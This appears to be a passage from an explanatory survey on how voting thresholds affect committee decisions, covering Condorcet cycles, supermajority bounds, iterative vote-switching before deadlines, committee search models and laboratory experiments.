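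| Price of revealing a vote | Penalty of 10 cents per unit | Penalty of 25 cents | Penalty of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 2.18 | 2.16 | 2.31 |
| $1.00 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.66 |
| $0.50 | 2.78 | 3.06 | 3.66 |

Participants chose lower thresholds when votes cost more, at every level of the penalty, as Buchanan and Tullock's theory predicts. A larger penalty raised the threshold clearly only when votes were cheap. No group ever chose unanimity. In seven of the 153 rounds the group failed to agree on a point, and each time the threshold was three or four.

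Hoffer and Niederjohn also concluded that lower thresholds made groups richer, but their evidence is weak. The groups picked their own thresholds, so cautious groups that chose four votes may have differed in other ways from bold groups that chose two. Some of the profit figures also look wrong. One average for groups that required a single vote is $318, although five people with $30 each have only $150 between them.

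Hoffer and Niederjohn report that earlier experiments comparing only simple majority with unanimity gave mixed results. Walker and colleagues (2000) had groups divide a shared resource. Among groups that chose their own rule and had symmetrical preferences, unanimity came closer to the largest total payoff. In an experiment by Dougherty and others (2014), simple majority more often led to an efficient outcome, meaning one where no alternative would make some members better off without making others worse off.

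### Majorities that overturn one another

A low threshold makes a decision easier to pass, but also easier to reverse. Suppose three voters are choosing Ada, Bruno or Chen for a post. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers Bruno, then Chen, then Ada, and the third prefers Chen, then Ada, then Bruno. Two of the three would rather have Ada than Bruno, two would rather have Bruno than Chen, and two would rather have Chen than Ada. Whoever holds the post, a majority would therefore like to replace them. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

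If the committee of nine splits into three camps of three with these rankings, six members support each replacement. With q = 5 or q = 6, the committee could keep replacing one candidate with another until its deadline, and the winner would be whichever candidate was ahead at that point. With q = 7, no candidate can displace another.

The same construction works for any number of options. With m options, m voters can rank them in a circle so that m − 1 voters prefer each option to the next. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that some option is safe from replacement, whatever the members' preferences, if q is greater than n(m − 1)/m, and that no lower threshold guarantees this. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) notes that the same condition also rules out cycles. The committee of nine therefore needs a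 threshold of seven votes for three or four options, eight votes for five to eight, and unanimity for nine or more.

Many decisions involve amounts of money rather than a list of candidates. If the options vary in d dimensions, such as the amounts spent on d separate programmes, and members prefer compromises to extremes, Greenberg's bound becomes q > nd/(d + 1). With one dimension, simple majority is enough. Dividing a fixed sum among nine people has eight dimensions, since eight shares determine the ninth, so the bound requires all nine votes. If eight votes were enough and each person had 10 of 90 points, any eight could vote to exclude the ninth and take 11.25 each.

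Real groups rarely have the worst possible preferences. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64% threshold rules out all cycles, however many dimensions the options differ on, if members' views are similar enough to meet two conditions. The first, in its simplest form, is that members prefer whichever option is closer to their favourite. The second is that the distribution of favourites has a single broad hump.

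The proof is geometric. Suppose a large electorate's favourite positions are spread evenly over a triangle, so that their average is the triangle's centre of gravity. The people who prefer a rival position to the average all lie on one side of a straight line that passes between the two. Moving that line back to the centre of gravity would only enlarge their side, and no line through the centre of gravity leaves more than 5/9 of the triangle on one side. With d dimensions the limit is 1 − (d/(d + 1))ᵈ, which grows towards 63.2% as d increases, so a 64% majority can never form against the average position. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved that the average position is also unbeatable at 64% under much more general conditions.

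The committee's three camps show why the conditions matter. Six votes out of nine are 67%, which is above 64%, and the cycle survives because opinions are concentrated in three separate places. A 64% threshold is therefore least reliable in a divided group, where members may want its protection most. (Venice's method for electing its doge, dating from 1268, used a supermajority that fits Caplin and Nalebuff's formula, according to Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*.)

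A lower threshold may be enough if cycles only need to be unlikely. In *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, Balasko and Crès (1997) treated every way of distributing an electorate across the m! possible rankings of m options as equally likely. They showed that when q of n votes are needed to win, the probability of a cycle is at most m!((1 − q/n)/0.4714)^(m!). Once q/n passes 53%, the term in brackets is less than 1, so the bound tends to zero as options are added. They concluded that cycles are rare above that threshold.

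That is too optimistic for short lists of options. MacIver points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that with three options and a 54% threshold the formula gives an upper limit of 5.18, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 1. In his simulations, about 6% of three-option elections had a cycle under simple majority, and about a quarter of those still had one at 54%. Bringing the chance of a cycle below one in a thousand took a threshold of 59% with three options and 57% with four.

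The evidence suggests that majority preferences cycle less often in actual electorates than in randomly drawn ones. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* drew samples from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States and rarely found cycles. Foley and Maskin (2025), in a University of Chicago primer on voting, likewise write that virtually every real election has a candidate who would beat each of the others head-to-head. Voters' views tend to fall roughly along a single left-right dimension, whereas a committee dividing up money has no such order to rely on.

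Supermajority rules also prevent cycles partly by preventing decisions. *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (Tovey, 1997) found that in Balasko and Crès's model, cycles become rare at any threshold above one half as the number of options grows, but "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare". With many options, hardly any has the required majority over another. The same happens with the committee's three camps. With q = 7, Ada could not be replaced if she already held the post, but if it is empty and every member votes for their favourite, nobody gets more than three votes.

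## Switching votes before the deadline

With q = 7, the committee's three camps of three never fill the post if every member keeps voting for a favourite. But if members would rather have any of the candidates than an empty post, they have a reason to give up their favourite before time runs out. Researchers call it *iterative voting* when members see the current count and may then change their votes.

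Much of this research concerns plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) traces the field to a 2010 result by Meir and colleagues, who showed that if members switch one at a time, each making the move that helps them most right away, they reach a point where nobody wants to switch again. Under plurality rule the group then has a winner, but a group of nine that needs seven votes can stop switching at 5–4 and have no decision.

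*Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (Bannikova, Dery and colleagues, 2021) adds a threshold and a deadline. Its main example is an academic hiring committee that loses the post it is trying to fill if it cannot agree before the next budget period.

### One switch per round

Every member first votes for their favourite, and T is the number of rounds that follow. In each round, the members who want to change their vote say so, and a random draw picks one of them. That member switches, and everyone sees the new totals before the next round. Members don't know one another's rankings and can't strike deals. All of them rank the default last.

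An option gains at most one vote per round, so with t rounds left it can still win only if it has at least q − t votes. Members look one round ahead. They consider which options could still win after each vote they might cast, and choose the vote that keeps the best option possible.

The first worked example, with the candidates renamed, has three members, a unanimity rule (q = 3) and two rounds (T = 2). The members' rankings form a Condorcet cycle: Ada, Bruno, Chen for the first member, Bruno, Chen, Ada for the second, and Chen, Ada, Bruno for the third. The opening vote is 1–1–1. Each candidate needs two more votes and two rounds remain, so any of them can still win, but all three will drop out if nobody switches now. Every member therefore asks to move to their second choice.

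Suppose the draw picks the first member, who switches to Bruno. Bruno now has two votes with one round left, and no other candidate can catch up. The third member likes Bruno least, but the only alternative is leaving the post empty, so they switch too. The recorded vote is 3–0 for a candidate who began with one supporter.

The first draw decided the winner. If it had picked the second member, Chen would have won, and if it had picked the third, Ada would have. With q = 2, no member would switch in the first round, because each member's favourite could still win in the second. A single switch in the last round would then give the same lottery between the three candidates, but no member would have to vote for their least favourite.

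### What the opening vote settles

The group reaches a decision if and only if some option starts with at least q − T votes. An option that starts with fewer can't reach q even if it gains a vote in every round. If some option starts with enough, the last option that can still reach q never drops out, because anyone who can prevent that would rather do so than end up with the default.

The committee of nine split 5–3–1 between Ada, Bruno and Chen on its first ballot, with three weeks left. If only one member could switch each week, a candidate could gain at most three votes before the deadline. Ada could therefore reach any threshold up to eight. Under unanimity, she would fall one vote short and the post would stay empty.

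An option that meets this condition and starts with more than half the votes always wins, because its majority never shrinks. Nobody leaves an option for one with fewer votes, because if the smaller option could survive with one extra vote, the larger one would survive with the votes it already has.

The option that leads at the start can lose if it lacks a majority. Bannikova and colleagues measure the worst-case loss of initial support by the *additive price of anarchy*, which is the leader's opening votes minus those of the least-supported option that could end up winning. By the two results above, the winner started with at least q − T votes, and a leader who lost started with at most half of n, rounded down (written ⌊n/2⌋). The loss is therefore at most ⌊n/2⌋ + T − q, or zero if that is negative. When T is at least q, the winner must still have started with at least one vote, so the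 limit is ⌊n/2⌋ − 1.

The table applies this to a group of ten with three rounds. Its last two columns show how often the group would decide if each member were equally likely to favour any of three candidates.

| Threshold q (n = 10, T = 3) | Opening votes the leading option needs | Worst-case loss of initial support | Chance of a decision with no switching | Chance with three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
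| 6 | 3 | 2 | 23% | 100% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 6% | 100% |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 1% | 63% |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 0.005% | 6% |

With three rounds of switching, a threshold of nine is as decisive as a threshold of six with none. More generally, each extra round increases decisiveness as much as lowering the threshold by one vote, and it weakens the link between the outcome and initial support by the same amount.

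A loss of two votes at q = 6 can happen as follows. Ada opens with five votes, Bruno with three and Chen with two, and Chen's supporters prefer Bruno to Ada. Chen can't reach six, so his supporters move to Bruno in the first two rounds, which makes it 5–5. With one round left, all ten members would rather switch than leave the post empty, and the draw picks one of them. If it picks an Ada supporter, Bruno wins, and if it picks a Bruno supporter, Ada wins. Ada therefore loses half the time to Bruno, who began two votes behind her.

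### Initial support and total benefit

When a candidate loses initial support, the group is not necessarily worse off. Suppose, in the same example, that a member gets 2 points from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their third, that Ada's supporters rank Bruno second, and that Bruno's supporters rank Ada last. Appointing Bruno is then worth 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 points, and appointing Ada only 10.

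*Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) studied this gap between the two measures under plurality rule with no deadline. Earlier work had shown that the final winner starts at most one vote behind the first leader. Kavner and Xia proved that the loss of total benefit can still grow in proportion to the number of members, because two options with equal first-choice support can differ greatly in how everyone else ranks them. But when all rankings are equally likely, switching raises expected total benefit, mainly because members whose favourites have no chance settle a near-tie in favour of the option that more people prefer.

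In one of their examples, nine members choose among three candidates for a job, and each candidate is the first choice of three members. Three members rank Ada, Chen, Bruno; two rank Bruno, Chen, Ada; one ranks Bruno, Ada, Chen; and three rank Chen, Bruno, Ada. A fixed tie-break would give Ada the job, although five members rank her last. When members can switch votes, Bruno or Chen always wins. On the 2-1-0 scale, Ada scores 7 points, Bruno 9 and Chen 11. The loss of initial support is zero whoever wins, because all three candidates start with the same number of votes.

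Switching can't help an option that nobody ranks first. Suppose nine members split evenly among three candidates but all rank a fourth, Dana, second. She would beat each of the others 6–3, but she starts with no votes, and nobody switches to an option with fewer votes than the one they are leaving, so she can never win. Bannikova and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) addresses it with a different procedure. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes an option, which then faces the previous winner in a simple-majority vote. After only a few rounds, the option that beats all others is almost certain to be the winner. This procedure picks a winner by simple majority, however, so a group that needs eight votes out of ten would still have to find the rest.

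### Simulations under unanimity

Bannikova and colleagues simulated groups of 10, 20 and 30 voters, always with q = n. Four data sets contained random rankings of five to eight options. The other four contained real people's rankings of sushi, T-shirt designs and, in two different years, university courses. For each data set and group size, the researchers drew 20 sets of voters, and for each deadline they ran the process 30,000 times. The table gives the smallest T at which every run reached agreement.

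| Data set | Options | 10 voters | 20 voters | 30 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 5 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Random rankings | 6 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Random rankings | 7 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Random rankings | 8 | 8 | 16 | 25 |
| T-shirts | 11 | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| Sushi | 10 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| Courses 2003 | 8 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Courses 2004 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

These figures reflect the voters' preferences more than the process. Agreement depends only on whether the leading option starts with at least n − T votes, so each entry is n minus the leading option's smallest opening vote count among the 20 samples. In the 2004 course data, the leading course always had at least four of ten first choices, so six rounds were enough for it to collect the rest. The real rankings mostly needed fewer rounds than the random ones because people's tastes overlapped.

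The same reasoning applies to thresholds the simulations left out. Lowering q by one vote reduces the number of rounds needed by one, so ten voters from the 2004 course data would need only three rounds with q = 7.

The simulations compared two kinds of voter. *Lazy* voters switch only if doing so improves the best outcome still possible for them. *Proactive* voters also switch to add a vote to that outcome when it is not yet in danger. Both kinds needed the same number of rounds and had the same worst-case loss of initial support, but proactive voters changed their votes more often. With ten voters from the 2004 course data, proactive voters averaged 5.7 changes and lazy voters 3.6. Bannikova and colleagues concluded that proactive voters gain nothing from their extra effort.

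That is true of the group but not always of the individual. In one of their examples, five members must be unanimous within four rounds, and the opening vote is Ada 2, Bruno 2, Chen 1. Chen's supporter prefers Bruno to Ada. If this member is proactive and switches to Bruno in the first round, Bruno is sure to win. If all five are lazy, nobody switches in the first round. In the second, both leaders are about to drop out of contention, so everyone asks to switch. Bruno wins if the draw picks Chen's supporter or either of Ada's, and Ada wins if it picks one of Bruno's. Waiting therefore cuts Bruno's chance of winning from 100% to 60%.

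With ten voters, the simulated loss of initial support was zero for every deadline up to six rounds. At the longest deadlines it averaged between 0.05 and 1.5 votes, depending on the data set, compared with a theoretical limit of four. Bannikova and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds, but the true worst case may be somewhat higher because a sample of runs can miss an unlikely bad winner.

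### Students and software players

Seventy-two students then played the process as an online game. Eight players each received a random ranking of five pictures and had to agree unanimously on one within ten rounds. A player earned 100 points if the group chose their favourite, with fewer points for each lower choice, down to 20 for the last. If the group didn't agree, everyone got nothing. The points counted towards a course grade. Some games included two software players that followed the lazy strategy, and the students didn't know whether they were playing against people or software.

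| Players | Games | Games that reached agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Eight students | 120 | 105 (88%) |
| Six students and two software players | 144 | 137 (95%) |
| Eight software players | 1,250 | 1,250 (100%) |

Eight players never need more than seven switches, so ten rounds were always enough. All 22 failures therefore came from how the students played. Some switched to a picture they liked less than the current leader, or to one that was both less popular and less attractive than another choice. All-student games with at least one such move ended in agreement 82% of the time. Even games without any reached agreement only 89% of the time, probably because some students refused to switch when the group needed them to. The researchers did not count these refusals as irrational moves.

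Part of the improvement from adding software comes from having fewer people who can block. If each student is equally likely to prevent agreement, the all-student results imply 90% agreement with six students. The actual rate was 95%, with seven failures instead of the expected 14 or so. That suggests the software players also helped the group recover from students' mistakes, but the evidence is modest because the same students played many games.

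The software-only games also had the highest average points, even though they lost more initial support than all-student games without irrational moves. In their 2022 summary, Bannikova and colleagues suggest that people may often do best to let software vote for them. But the software always gives way in the end, and they note that one student among software players could steer the result towards their preferred option. The advice therefore works best if everybody delegates, because anyone who refuses may gain at the others' expense.

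Gvirts and Dery used the same game in *Alexithymia and reaching group consensus* (2020), with 122 participants who each played with seven people or seven software players. Alexithymia is difficulty recognising and describing feelings. Participants who scored higher on one component of it were less successful at reaching agreement with people, but not with software. This suggests that reading other players is part of the task when they don't follow a fixed strategy.

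### Members who prefer the default

A decision is no longer guaranteed if some members prefer the default to certain options. An option then needs at least q − T opening votes and at least q members who find it acceptable. Suppose each of ten members has a 95% chance of preferring the leading candidate to an empty post. The chance that at least q of them do is 99% for q = 8, 91% for q = 9 and 60% for q = 10.

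Even an option that meets both conditions may not prevent deadlock, because members don't know what the others will refuse. Suppose that in the three-member example the third member would rather leave the post empty than appoint Bruno. If the first draw picks the first member, who moves to Bruno, Bruno is the only candidate left and the third member refuses him. The group deadlocks one time in three, although everyone could have accepted Ada or Chen. With q = 2 it would always decide, but a third of the time it would appoint a candidate whom the third member considers worse than an empty post.

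### Members who look further ahead

Bannikova and colleagues justify their assumption that voters are short-sighted by citing experiments in which most people think only a step or two ahead, even in simple games. If members think further ahead, the strength of their preferences matters as well as how they rank the options.

In the three-member example, suppose the first member expects the other two to ask for a switch. If this member asks as well, Ada, Bruno and Chen each have a one-third chance. If not, the draw is between the other two members, which leaves an even chance of Ada, the first member's favourite, and Chen, the least liked. If Bruno is worth less than halfway between Chen and Ada, this member does better to stay quiet. All three can reason in the same way. It is not stable for any one of them to volunteer every time, because one of the three would then do better by changing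 their own behaviour. Sometimes nobody volunteers and the post stays empty, although everyone considers that the worst outcome. (A member who can bear delay better than the others has yet another reason to wait.)

*Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) reports results that fit this prediction, though the rules were different. Groups of 36 students had one minute to agree unanimously on red or blue, or nobody earned anything. Players could switch as often as they liked but saw only the choices of their neighbours in a network. When preferences were mild, with one side earning $1.25 for red and $0.75 for blue and the other side the reverse, 19 of 27 runs ended in agreement. When the amounts were $1.50 and $0.50, only 14 of 27 did. Agreement was most common, in 22 of 27 runs, when one side had a strong preference and the other a mild one, and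 the side with the stronger preference usually won.

### Members who switch together

The committee of nine holds a ballot every week, so all its members can change their votes at the same time. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) points out that the exact moment of switching does not matter, provided that everyone can adjust before the next count appears.

When members can switch at the same time, a candidate can gain more than one vote per round. Under unanimity, the four members who did not vote for Ada could all move to her in a single week. But the group also loses the coordination that the draw provided. If ten members are split 5–5 with q = 6 and one round left, and all ten switch to avoid the default, the vote is 5–5 again with the two camps reversed.

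*Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) works out when simultaneous vote switching settles down under plurality rule. In its model, each voter sees a poll and chooses the vote most likely to matter if a few others change their minds. If both leaders are at least four votes ahead of every other candidate, everyone backs the leader they prefer in a single revision, and nobody wants to switch again. The larger camp then wins under plurality rule, but with a two-thirds threshold, a 55–45 split would still leave the group without a decision. Any further concession would have to come from fear of the default outcome.

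When the race for second place is close, voters can keep switching in a cycle. Supporters of a weak fourth candidate may move to the third-placed candidate just as some of that candidate's own supporters leave. Weigel and colleagues found cycles with only three candidates, including some in which the winner alternates, and larger groups can have longer cycles. Close races for second place become rare in large electorates with random preferences, but a small committee can't count on avoiding them.

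In papal conclaves, too, everyone revotes at once. *The Conclave Process* (Benjamini and colleagues, 2026) models a conclave of n cardinals who each start with one vote. On every later ballot, a cardinal's chance of voting for a candidate is proportional to that candidate's previous vote count raised to a power α. If α is above 1, leaders attract more than their share of votes, and the number of ballots needed for unanimity hardly grows with n. If α is exactly 1, unanimity takes about 2n ballots, and if α is below 1, the number grows at least exponentially with n. The number of ballots needed to reach two thirds is of the same order as for unanimity.

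In a group of a hundred split 60–40 between two candidates, with α = 2, the leader's expected share rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over the next four ballots, so a two-thirds majority takes about one more ballot and unanimity takes four or five. The cardinals in this model have no preferences of their own, so nobody ever blocks. A strict threshold therefore adds only a few ballots if members are willing to follow the leader.

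In the experiment by Kearns and colleagues, where players could switch freely, the opening majority also did not always win. In 27 of the 81 runs, the researchers gave a minority of 6, 9 or 14 players the most connections and a preference for the less popular colour. Twenty-four of these groups agreed, always on the minority's colour. Most players usually began with the majority's colour and then followed their well-connected neighbours. This result probably depended more on what the players could see than on how often they could switch. Members of a hiring committee, by contrast, all see the same totals.

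Other groups with deadlines don't allow switching. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) studies a choice between two options in which each member votes at most once, so every vote cast leaves fewer members who could still change the result. It also describes how elections to the Security Council of Arbitrum, a blockchain network, discourage people from waiting until the last moment. Votes cast late in the voting period count for progressively less, reaching zero at the deadline.

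## Waiting for a better proposal

Suppose the committee of nine interviews one candidate a week, instead of starting with Ada, Bruno and Chen, and must vote straight away because anyone it turns down takes another job. A member may vote no simply because they expect someone better next week, even if they have no rival candidate in mind and no wish to block.

Economists call this problem *committee search*. Members can only accept a proposal or wait for the next one, whereas in bargaining a member designs the proposal. (Groups also wait to gather evidence about a single proposal, which is a different problem.) In the model in *On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010), each round brings a new proposal that is worth a different amount to each member. The search ends when q of the n members accept a proposal. If that never happens, everybody gets 0. Each round of waiting multiplies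 the value of the eventual decision by a discount factor δ, so with δ = 0.95 each round reduces the value by 5%.

A member compares the proposal in front of them with the *value of waiting*, V, which is what they can expect on average from a search that starts afresh. Since the next proposal comes a round later, they vote yes if today's proposal gives them at least δV. This is their minimum acceptable value. It depends on how choosy the other members are, whose choices depend in turn on everybody else's, so the model looks for values of V that are consistent with one another. If a proposal passes with probability P in each round, and the ones that pass are worth E to a member on average, then

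V = E × P/(1 − δ + δP)

The fraction is the share of the value left after waiting. With δ = 0.95, it is 95% if half of all proposals pass and 69% if one in ten passes.

A committee can therefore lose total benefit through delay, which makes the fraction smaller, and through bad acceptances, which make E smaller. At any given level of choosiness, a higher threshold reduces bad acceptances and increases delay. If all proposals have the same total benefit and differ only in who gets it, there are no bad acceptances to prevent. Compte and Jehiel show that in this case every reduction in q makes the members better off on average.

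### The best threshold in a large committee

Some proposals are usually better than others for the group as a whole. Compte and Jehiel model this by splitting a proposal's worth to each member into a common value, which is the same for everyone, and a personal part, which differs between members and averages zero. In a large committee the personal parts cancel out, so the common value equals the average benefit.

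Their main result is that when the committee is large and its members are patient, the best threshold share q/n equals the probability that a member's personal part is above zero. This is the proportion of members who gain more than average from a typical proposal. If personal parts are distributed symmetrically, the best share is one half.

One person choosing on behalf of everybody would accept a proposal when its common value is at least δV. A member whose personal part is zero uses the same test, so the committee chooses well if that member's vote is decisive. This happens when q/n is the share of members who like the proposal better than that member does.

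In Compte and Jehiel's example, δ is 0.95, the common value is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 3, and each personal part is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Solving their equations for four thresholds gives the following results.

| Share q/n | Passes if common value exceeds | Chance of passing per round | Average common value of what passes | Part left after waiting | Average benefit |
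|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.46 | 38% | 2.23 | 93% | 2.07 |
| 1/2 | 2.07 | 23% | 2.53 | 86% | 2.18 |
| 3/4 | 2.46 | 13% | 2.73 | 76% | 2.07 |
| 1 | 2.69 | 8% | 2.85 | 63% | 1.78 |

Under unanimity, each member will accept a value as low as 1.69, the lowest minimum at any threshold in the table. But in a large committee somebody's personal part is always close to −1, so a proposal needs a common value of about 2.69 to satisfy everyone. The proposals that pass are excellent, but the committee waits 13 rounds for one on average. With a threshold of one quarter it waits fewer than three rounds, but members accept mediocre proposals because they fear that a different quarter of the committee will adopt something worse.

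Greater patience doesn't solve unanimity's problem, because more patient members are also choosier. If δ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance that a proposal passes under unanimity falls from 8% to 2% a round, and the average wait grows from 13 rounds to more than 50. As δ approaches 1, the average benefit approaches 3, the highest possible, with a threshold of one half, but only 2 under unanimity, where delay still uses up a third of the value.

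The best threshold can be far from one half when personal parts are lopsided. Suppose a region is choosing a landfill site, and every possible site would hurt one district in ten badly and leave the other nine slightly better off than average. The best threshold is about 90%. If each proposal is a grant that enriches one district in ten, the best threshold is about 10%, which few groups would tolerate. Both figures assume that quality is judged by total benefit alone and that a different tenth of the districts wins or loses each time.

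If the same members always side with each other, there may be no threshold that works well. Compte and Jehiel's preliminary draft *Group decision making* (2011) divides a large group into subgroups with opposed interests. With three equal subgroups and symmetrical individual differences in members' preferences, any threshold above one half causes harmful delay, and any threshold below two thirds lets two subgroups adopt a proposal that hurts the third, so every threshold has at least one of these faults.

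### What a deadline changes

In the example above, members could search indefinitely. If they had only five rounds and behaved the same way, they would reach a decision 91% of the time with a threshold of one quarter, 73% with one half, 51% with three quarters and 33% under unanimity. But a deadline would also change what they accept, because waiting becomes less attractive as time runs out.

Kamada and Muto (2011), in *Multi-Agent Search with Deadline*, analyse this with the example of a couple who must find a flat by 1 September. A broker tells them about flats at random times, both must agree to take one, and they cannot hold a flat while they look for another. They move in on the same date whichever flat they choose, so the only downside of waiting is the risk of ending up homeless.

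Each person's minimum acceptable value again equals their value of waiting. Slightly more time raises this minimum by the chance that an acceptable flat turns up in that extra time, multiplied by the average gain from getting it. At the deadline, both accept anything better than the default.

Suppose the couple expect about ten flats in ten weeks. Each flat gives each partner a payoff, the two payoffs add up to at most 1, and all such combinations are equally likely. At the start, each partner insists on at least 0.37, and only 7% of flats satisfy both. With one week left, each accepts as little as 0.17, and 43% of flats satisfy both. They have an 86% chance of finding a flat in time, compared with 50% if they kept their opening standards throughout.

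The same equations imply that each extra member makes agreement harder under unanimity, because the members' payoffs still add up to at most 1.

| Members (q = n) | Chance of agreement, about 10 proposals | Chance of agreement, about 100 proposals | Share of the time used when proposals are very frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | over 99% | 33% |
| 2 | 86% | 97% | 57% |
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 69% |
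| 5 | 59% | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 39% | 53% | 90% |

The last column comes from Kamada and Muto's main result. More frequent proposals give a group more chances to agree, but they also make its members choosier. The two effects balance, so even a group that sees thousands of proposals does not settle almost at once. On average, a group of n members uses n²/(n² + n + 1) of its time. Larger groups take longer partly because each member expects the others to lower their standards later, so waiting is worthwhile. Conflicting tastes strengthen this effect, since the proposals that the others will accept only near the deadline include some that are especially good for the member who waits.

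The large committee in Compte and Jehiel's example can also plan for a five-round deadline. In the fifth round, members accept anything worth more than the default of 0. From this, they can work out what reaching the fifth round is worth to them, which sets the least they will accept in the fourth, and so on back to the first.

| Share q/n | Chance of passing, first round | Chance of passing, fifth round | Decision within five rounds, standards fixed | Decision within five rounds, standards falling |
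|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 44% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| 1/2 | 30% | 75% | 73% | 96% |
| 3/4 | 19% | 63% | 51% | 89% |
| 1 | 11% | 50% | 33% | 77% |

Falling standards more than double decisiveness under unanimity, but a simple majority is still more decisive, because even in the last round a quarter of all proposals would benefit the average member but leave somebody worse off than the default. The average benefit is 1.98 under a simple majority and 1.68 under unanimity, so a simple majority does better, as it does without a deadline.

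These figures are for a committee in which every member knows the deadline and trusts the others to lower their standards. Members who think the committee can get an extension have less reason to lower theirs.

### When members judge different things

So far, each member has known exactly what a proposal is worth to them, but on many committees members are specialists who can assess only one aspect of it. *Specialization and partisanship in committee search* (Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) studies hiring committees that decide by unanimity. Each member cares about all of a candidate's attributes but gives extra weight to the one in their own field, and pays a fixed cost for each interview. The larger the extra weight, the more the members' interests conflict.

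More conflict makes members less demanding if they can all see every attribute, and more demanding if each sees only their own. Suppose there are two members and two attributes, each interview costs 0.01, and each attribute is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. If both members see both attributes and weight them equally, they require an average score of 0.75. If each member cares only about a different attribute, each requires 0.73 on it. More conflict makes it rarer for a candidate to please both members, so each settles for less to shorten the search.

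Specialists who see only their own attribute start with a lower standard. If they weight the two attributes equally, each requires a score of 0.66 on their own attribute, because the other's yes vote is a sign that the candidate's second score is good too. If each cares only about their own attribute, the second score doesn't matter to them and the standard rises to 0.73. The average search then takes 14 interviews instead of 9.

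Members end up worse off when their interests conflict more, whichever attributes they can see. Committees of specialists and committees of generalists also hire different people. When both members weight the attributes equally, specialists accept a candidate who scores 0.7 on each attribute, while generalists reject them. Generalists hire a candidate who scores 1.0 on one attribute and 0.6 on the other, but one of the specialists vetoes them.

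Moldovanu and Shi also show that a specialist with sole power to hire can gain by giving a veto to a colleague in another field, if interviews are cheap enough. The search takes longer, but the colleague's judgement improves the choice. The earlier models leave out this benefit of a higher threshold because their members have nothing to learn from one another's votes.

### When proposals differ in one respect

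The number of ways proposals can differ also matters. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *Bargaining and Majority Rules*, show that if proposals vary along a single dimension, such as the size of a budget, at most two members determine the outcome, whatever the threshold.

If the nine committee members are ranked from the one who wants the smallest budget to the one who wants the largest, and q = 7, any seven supporters must include someone in seventh place or higher and someone in third place or lower. A small budget therefore has to be large enough for the seventh member, and a large one has to be small enough for the third. With q = 5, both have to be acceptable to the fifth member. Under unanimity, a small budget has to be large enough for the ninth member, and a large one has to be small enough for the first. Raising the threshold thus moves power outwards from the middle but doesn't spread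 it among more people.

The range of proposals that can pass is also narrow in this case. When proposals differ in many respects, the range is wide at every threshold except unanimity, and every member affects the outcome. The threshold then has more effect on how predictable the decision is.

### Small committees and laboratory tests

The case against unanimity in Compte and Jehiel's model depends on the committee being large. Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman (2007) proved in *Search by Committee* that unanimity is the best rule for a committee of fixed size once its members are patient enough. In their model, members' tastes are independent and proposals have no common value.

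As in Rae's analysis, a higher q protects members from proposals they oppose but blocks more of the ones they want. In this model a blocked proposal only delays the decision, and delay matters less to patient members. For a three-member committee whose payoffs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the model gives the following average benefit.

| Discount factor δ | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 3 |
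|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Unanimity is best only if δ is above about 0.996, which means each round of delay must reduce the value by less than half a percent. Such a small loss is plausible for a committee that interviews every day for a permanent post, but less so for one that meets once a month.

Albrecht and colleagues also proved that committee members are always less choosy than someone searching alone, because they can't count on the committee to stop when they want it to. Even so, the committee may search for longer. With δ = 0.8, a lone searcher accepts anything above 0.5 and stops in half of all rounds. Members of a committee of five with q = 4 accept anything above 0.39, but at least four of them agree in only 36% of rounds. Hizen, Kawata and Sasaki (2012) tested this model in a laboratory. Participants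 were more willing to stop in committees than alone. Committees searched for longer than individuals under unanimity and for less time when a single vote was enough to stop.

Mak, Seale and colleagues (2018), in *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees*, added a deadline. Committees of three students saw up to 40 options in random order. Each student learned only how the current option ranked among those seen so far, in their own order of preference, and then voted to accept or reject it. The group could not return to a rejected option, and if it turned down the first 39, it got the last one. Students earned more the better the chosen option ranked among all 40, and searching cost them nothing.

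In the first experiment, the three students' preferences were unrelated. A rank of 1 is best, and an option picked at random would have an average rank of 20.5.

| Threshold q (n = 3) | Predicted average rank | Actual average rank | Predicted options seen | Actual options seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 13.2 | 27.3 | 22.0 |

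Unanimity gave the best results, as the theory for this game predicts. The students under unanimity stopped searching too early, and the other groups searched for too long. Mak and colleagues suggest that repeated vetoes made students under unanimity more aware of the conflict ahead, which led them to compromise too soon. A student's vote differed from the group's decision 32% of the time under unanimity and about half as often at the other thresholds.

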